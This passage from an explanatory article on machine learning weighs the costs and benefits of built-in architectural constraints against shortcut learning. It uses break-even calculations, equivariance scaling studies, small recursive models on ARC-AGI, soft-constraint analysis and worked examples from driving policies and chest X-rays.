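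The mutual information penalty did well without rebalancing, but it needed 132 passes through the X-rays, compared with 9 for plain training. On handwritten digits with line thickness as the confounder, no method improved much on plain training until thickness had a correlation above 85% with the label, so a test at only one correlation strength can miss a constraint's benefit.

All these methods require a label for the confounder, and the inverted test checks only the labeled signal. Müller and Berens cite a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source. Networks could identify the source from markers, annotations or image borders, and a network that loses one of these cues can switch to another. A test that reverses only the markers would miss this switch, but testing on X-rays from a hospital that supplied both positive and negative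 cases could reveal it.

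## What constraints cost and when they are worth it

After a test confirms that a constraint removes a shortcut, designers still have to decide whether the improvement on shifted data is worth the accuracy they lose elsewhere. This depends on where the network's errors come from and how often the spurious signal will mislead it in use.

### Where the error comes from

Let F be the set of functions that a network can express, B_F the lowest loss that any function in F reaches on the training distribution P, and f the function that training finds. The loss on a shifted distribution P′ then splits into three terms:

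R_P′(f) = B_F + [R_P(f) − B_F] + [R_P′(f) − R_P(f)]

The first term is the loss that remains because the network cannot express a better function. The second is the loss from limited data or incomplete training. The third is the extra loss on shifted data, and shortcuts are a major cause of it.

A hard constraint removes functions from F, so B_F stays the same or rises. It rises if the designers remove something useful, as they might by excluding the doctors' ink on skin-cancer photographs. The second term usually falls, because fewer wrong functions fit a small sample. The third term falls if the constraint excludes the shortcut. A soft constraint leaves F and B_F unchanged and can affect only the other two terms.

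More data and computation shrink the second term. They do little to shrink the third if the new data contain the same correlation as the old.

*Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a trained sampler, a program that draws examples from a probability distribution given by a formula. One version had scale equivariance built in, so that stretching the distribution stretched the samples to match. It generalised better to modified distributions than the unconstrained version, but performed somewhat worse on the family of distributions it had trained on. The paper suggests that the unconstrained version learned the typical scale of that family, which helped on the family itself but hurt on the modified distributions.

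### A break-even calculation

Suppose a constraint lowers accuracy by c points on ordinary cases and raises it by g points on shifted ones. If a share s of the cases met in use are shifted, average accuracy changes by

sg − (1 − s)c

which is positive when s is greater than c/(c + g).

In *OccamNets*, a network with early exits and a limit on the image area it uses scored 0.9 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-18 on COCO-on-Places pictures with the usual backgrounds, and 7.8 points higher on pictures whose familiar backgrounds did not match the object. It therefore improves overall accuracy when more than 0.9/8.7, or about 10%, of the pictures are mismatched. The table gives this break-even share for each method compared with the ResNet-18, which scored 84.9%, 35.6% and 53.2% on the three tests.

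| Method | Usual backgrounds | Mismatched backgrounds | New backgrounds | Break-even, mismatched | Break-even, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OccamNet | 84.0% | 43.4% | 55.8% | 10% | 26% |
| ResNet-18 with predictive group invariance | 77.5% | 42.7% | 52.8% | 51% | never |
| OccamNet with predictive group invariance | 82.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 21% | 50% |

Predictive group invariance gained almost as much as OccamNet on mismatched backgrounds. But it lost 7.4 points on the usual ones, so it is worth using only if about half the cases are mismatched.

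The 10% break-even share is a rough estimate. Each accuracy is an average of five runs, and the variation between runs gives the 0.9-point accuracy loss a standard error of about 0.5. The true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 2 points, which would put the break-even share between zero and about 20%.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on a shifted case does k times as much harm as one on an ordinary case, the condition becomes

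s > c/(c + kg)

With k = 10, OccamNet pays when only about 1% of the cases are mismatched.

Designers can estimate s without training anything, by collecting pictures from where the network will be used and counting how many have an unusual background. With 200 pictures, an estimate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 points. If almost none are shifted, the constraint has drawbacks and no benefit. On 100 classes of ImageNet, where Shrestha and colleagues expected less bias, the right class was among their network's top five guesses for 92.1% of pictures, compared with 92.6% for ResNet-18.

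### The argument for leaving structure out

The best-known argument against built-in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computation win in the end. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search defeated the world champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, and in speech recognition, statistical methods displaced hand-written knowledge of words and sounds. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that progress later stalls and the knowledge can hinder it. He advises building in only methods that can discover structure, and lists symmetries among the things to leave out.

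One of his examples fits this advice poorly. He credits modern computer vision to networks that use only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", and both are architecture constraints. The history he describes is better evidence for using fewer, more general constraints than for using none.

AlphaFold 3, a 2024 program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules, is a more recent example. Rotating a molecule does not change its structure, so rotational equivariance is correct for this task. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) quotes the program's developers as saying they found that the architecture did not need this symmetry and left it out for simplicity. According to the paper, equivariant layers also use operations that run slowly on hardware designed for multiplying large matrices, and several research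 groups have found such networks hard to tune. In industry, the time people spend developing and debugging a model can matter more than the computation.

### Experiments on symmetry at scale

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a large amount of data and computation makes built-in symmetry unnecessary. The task was to predict the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. Each network received the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicted their positions at a third. Using 400,000 simulated scenes, the study compared a standard transformer with an otherwise similar one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections, to isolate the effect of the symmetry.

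They varied the training computation C from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, using enough data that no example had to repeat. The lowest test loss for each budget followed

standard: 1.03/C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

By these formulas, the standard transformer's loss was about 2.3 times as high at the smallest budget and 1.8 times as high at the largest. If the formulas held exactly, the two curves would meet at roughly 10^27 operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to show that the gap is closing.

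Without augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the examples, the equivariant transformer's advantage over the standard transformer grew as the dataset shrank. The standard transformer matched the equivariant one on limited data when it was trained with augmentation for thousands of passes.

Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. It covers one task, and its largest compute budget is about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used. Training time also differed by up to ten times between networks with the same operation count, partly because the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Both networks had built-in structure. They treated the pieces of surface as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid whole, and the researchers report that enforcing rigidity improved the results substantially.

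Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a gap between architectures that widens with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The loss again fell as a power of the computation, but the exponent differed greatly between architectures. The last column of the table is calculated from these exponents.

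| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no symmetry built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

Symmetry alone probably does not explain these differences. EGNN and GemNet-OC both respect rotation, but their exponents are far apart, and EGNN's is close to that of the unconstrained network. The richer geometric information in the last two networks seems to matter at least as much as symmetry. The experiment also omitted a denoising pretraining step that some successful unconstrained models use.

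A later paper on the same kind of task, *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), reports instead that large models without built-in rotational symmetry matched the best equivariant models in accuracy and speed. The unconstrained models needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less compute.

The accuracy of such models is a poor guide to how well they have learned the symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested the symmetry separately, scoring each model between 0 and 1. Models with built-in rotational equivariance scored above 0.98 and mostly 1.000, while those that had to learn it scored near zero. A low score means that the symmetry error is measurable, but not necessarily large enough to spoil a prediction. The paper recommends training on more rotated copies, but making the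 symmetry nearly exact this way takes a very large number of them. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the remaining error shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of random copies, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many.

Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting and advise against any general rule. The experiments also leave out the hardest case for shortcuts, in which designers cannot generate examples where the spurious signal predicts nothing. Rotating a molecule on a computer does not change its energy, so designers can generate as many examples as they like in which orientation predicts nothing. A large unconstrained network with augmentation is then a serious alternative to a constraint. Designers often cannot generate the equivalent examples for a spurious signal, such as the same X-ray as another hospital's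 scanner would have recorded it. Sutton's argument is much weaker in that case, because extra computation reduces the second term of the error but not the third.

### Small recurrent models on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles have also been used to test built-in structure. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which repeatedly applies two small networks, one updating more often than the other. They justified this hierarchy by comparing it to the brain. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the headline claim was a score of 41% on the first version of the benchmark with only 27 million weights.

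ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) summarises the results. The hierarchy that gives the model its name raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0%, compared with an ordinary network that makes a single pass. Deep supervision, a training method in which the model improves its answer over several steps and is corrected after each one, raised accuracy much more, from 19% to 39%.

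Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model. It holds the question x, a current answer y and a set of working values z, and each improvement step runs as follows:

1. The network updates z six times, using x, y and the previous z.
2. It updates y once, using z and the previous y.
3. It repeats this cycle until it has completed three, then passes y and z to the next step. There are at most 16 steps.

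One step has the effective depth of a 42-layer network. With 7 million weights, the model scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the harder second version, higher than most large language models at the time.

Its ablations used 1,000 difficult Sudoku puzzles for training and 423,000 for testing. The full model solved 87.4% of the test puzzles. Accuracy fell to 82.4% with separate networks for y and z, and to 79.5% with four layers and fewer repetitions. The largest drop, to 56.5%, came from adjusting the weights based on only the last update instead of a full cycle. Sharing one small network across all the updates helped, but the training method again had a larger effect.

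A recurrent model this small is attractive when data, memory or computation are scarce. But the tests did not vary a spurious signal, so the scores do not show whether recurrence protects against one.

### Soft constraints that data can override

Designers who are unsure of a constraint can let the network depart from it when doing so fits the training data better. In a residual pathway prior, each layer adds the outputs of two paths, one that satisfies the constraint exactly and one that is unconstrained. A penalty keeps the unconstrained path's weights small unless larger weights reduce the training error enough to outweigh the penalty. Approximately equivariant networks similarly allow limited departures from a symmetry.

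This works well when the constraint is slightly wrong and the data show where. It can fail when the data reward a shortcut, as a small model makes clear. Let the label y have mean 0 and variance 1. The constrained path carries the intended signal, which equals y plus noise of variance v. The free path carries a spurious signal that equals y in every training example. The network gives these signals the weights a and b, and training on n examples minimises

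n[(1 − a − b)² + va²] + λb²

where the expression in square brackets is the average squared error and λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at

a = 1/(1 + v + nv/λ), b = (nv/λ)a

The table uses v = 0.1 and λ = 100. Its last column gives the average output when the label is +1 but the spurious signal points to −1.

| Training examples | Weight on intended signal | Weight on spurious signal | Output after reversal |
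|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.90 | −0.81 |

With 100 examples, the soft constraint keeps the network from using the spurious signal much, but with 10,000 the network relies on that signal almost entirely, because the training error counts for more while the penalty stays the same. A hard constraint would fix b at zero and give an output of 0.91 after reversal for any number of examples. However, the network's average squared error on ordinary data would then be about 0.09, which using the spurious signal could bring close to zero.

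If the intended signal had no noise, both signals would fit the training data perfectly and even a weak penalty would be enough to select the intended one, but few real signals are noise-free. Designers could keep the weights constant as the dataset grows by increasing the penalty strength λ in proportion to the dataset size n. They would still have to choose the ratio of λ to n, and validation data with the same spurious correlation would favour no penalty.

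A constraint imposed through the training objective is soft in the same sense. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trained a transformer with an objective that encourages its internal features to change predictably when a molecule rotates. In one comparison, its average force error was 255 units, against 600 for a transformer trained on rotated copies. Their energy errors were similar once they had enough data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a simpler penalty, based on the network's errors on five rotated copies of each example. This multiplied the computation per example by six and did not improve the scaling exponent, so it brought none of the scaling advantage they had found for equivariant architectures.

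Designers who choose a soft constraint can measure how far the trained network has departed from it. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) uses a relative error. For a layer with weights W, an input x and a transformation g, it is

‖W(gx) − g′(Wx)‖ / (‖W‖ ‖x‖)

where g′ is the matching transformation of the output. Multiplying the weights or the input by a constant does not change this value, so a network cannot reduce it merely by making all its numbers smaller. A small error in one layer is still no guarantee, since later layers can amplify a faint signal.

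It is also hard to predict whether a model will learn a symmetry that its architecture does not enforce. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* examined models that have rotational symmetry built in but must learn mirror symmetry from data. Some learned it almost perfectly and others with the same construction did not, and training set size alone did not predict which would.

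### Questions to ask before adding a constraint

The evidence so far suggests five questions, each of which designers can test.

1. Is the structure of the computation known, and is it correct? Designers can apply the change that the constraint treats as harmless and ask an expert whether the right answer stays the same. A 6 turned upside down fails this test. They should repeat the check when the task changes, even if the pictures do not. Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks suited several image datasets when they had to choose a class, but did worse when they had to output the class as a number. Learned activation functions that allow more complex functions then gave clear improvements.
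2. Can this structure separate the intended signal from the spurious one? Designers can take examples with the same label and train a small classifier to predict the spurious signal from whatever the constraint lets through. If it does better than guessing, some of the signal is probably still there.
3. Do the available data leave the correlation unbroken? Designers can count the exceptions and check whether editing could create more. If exceptions are plentiful or cheap to make, reweighting or augmentation may solve the problem without a new architecture.
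4. Does every path through the network respect the constraint? Changing only the spurious signal should leave the output of a hard-constrained network exactly as it was, so a single counterexample reveals a leak. Padding at the image border, a subsampling layer or an added path for object features can each cause one.
5. Does training find the intended solution? A constraint can permit the right solution without leading the network to it, as when DeepProbLog recognised 0.2% of the digits although no reasoning shortcut remained. Designers need a test with conflicting signals, several training runs and, for a model with named concepts, at least a few concept labels.

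A driving policy that learns from recordings is a good candidate for a constraint. Its spurious signal is the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and experts agree that the decision to brake should depend on the road. The light stays in a fixed part of the picture, so covering the same rectangle in every frame removes it, and the rectangle's outline doesn't reveal whether the light is on. The light always follows the brake in the recordings, so the data contain no examples where the shortcut fails. Randomly editing the light is an alternative, but covering it takes no more work and gives an exact guarantee that the policy can't use it.

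The fourth question needs more care because successive frames can also reveal the previous action. Designers may therefore have to give the policy only one frame. For the fifth, designers can test the policy in a simulator by checking whether the car pulls away when the traffic light turns green.

The break-even calculation also favours the constraint. In the earlier example, limiting the policy to the current picture lowered its score on recordings by 3 points. Once the policy controls the car, its own actions determine when the dashboard light comes on, so the correlation in the recordings no longer shows what a good driver would do. Nearly every case in use is therefore shifted, so any real gain on shifted cases outweighs the loss on recordings.

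Architectural constraints are poorly suited to a collection of chest X-rays in which almost all the COVID-19 cases come from one source. Nobody can specify the steps for recognising the disease from the lungs in an image, so designers have no known computation to build in. Some clues to the source, such as text in a corner, are easy to mask, but others, such as traces of the scanner and of file compression, extend over every pixel of the lungs, and no mask or symmetry separates them from the signs of disease. Source and disease are almost perfectly correlated in the data, which makes a constraint desirable but difficult to test. Designers also cannot calculate the break-even share, because they have no shifted cases on which to measure the gain.

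Collecting X-rays from a hospital that supplied both positive and negative cases would be a better use of effort here. Simple methods can work with even a small share of exceptions. In Müller and Berens' X-ray task, for example, repeating images from the rare combinations closed most of the gap between the ordinary and inverted tests without any change to the network.
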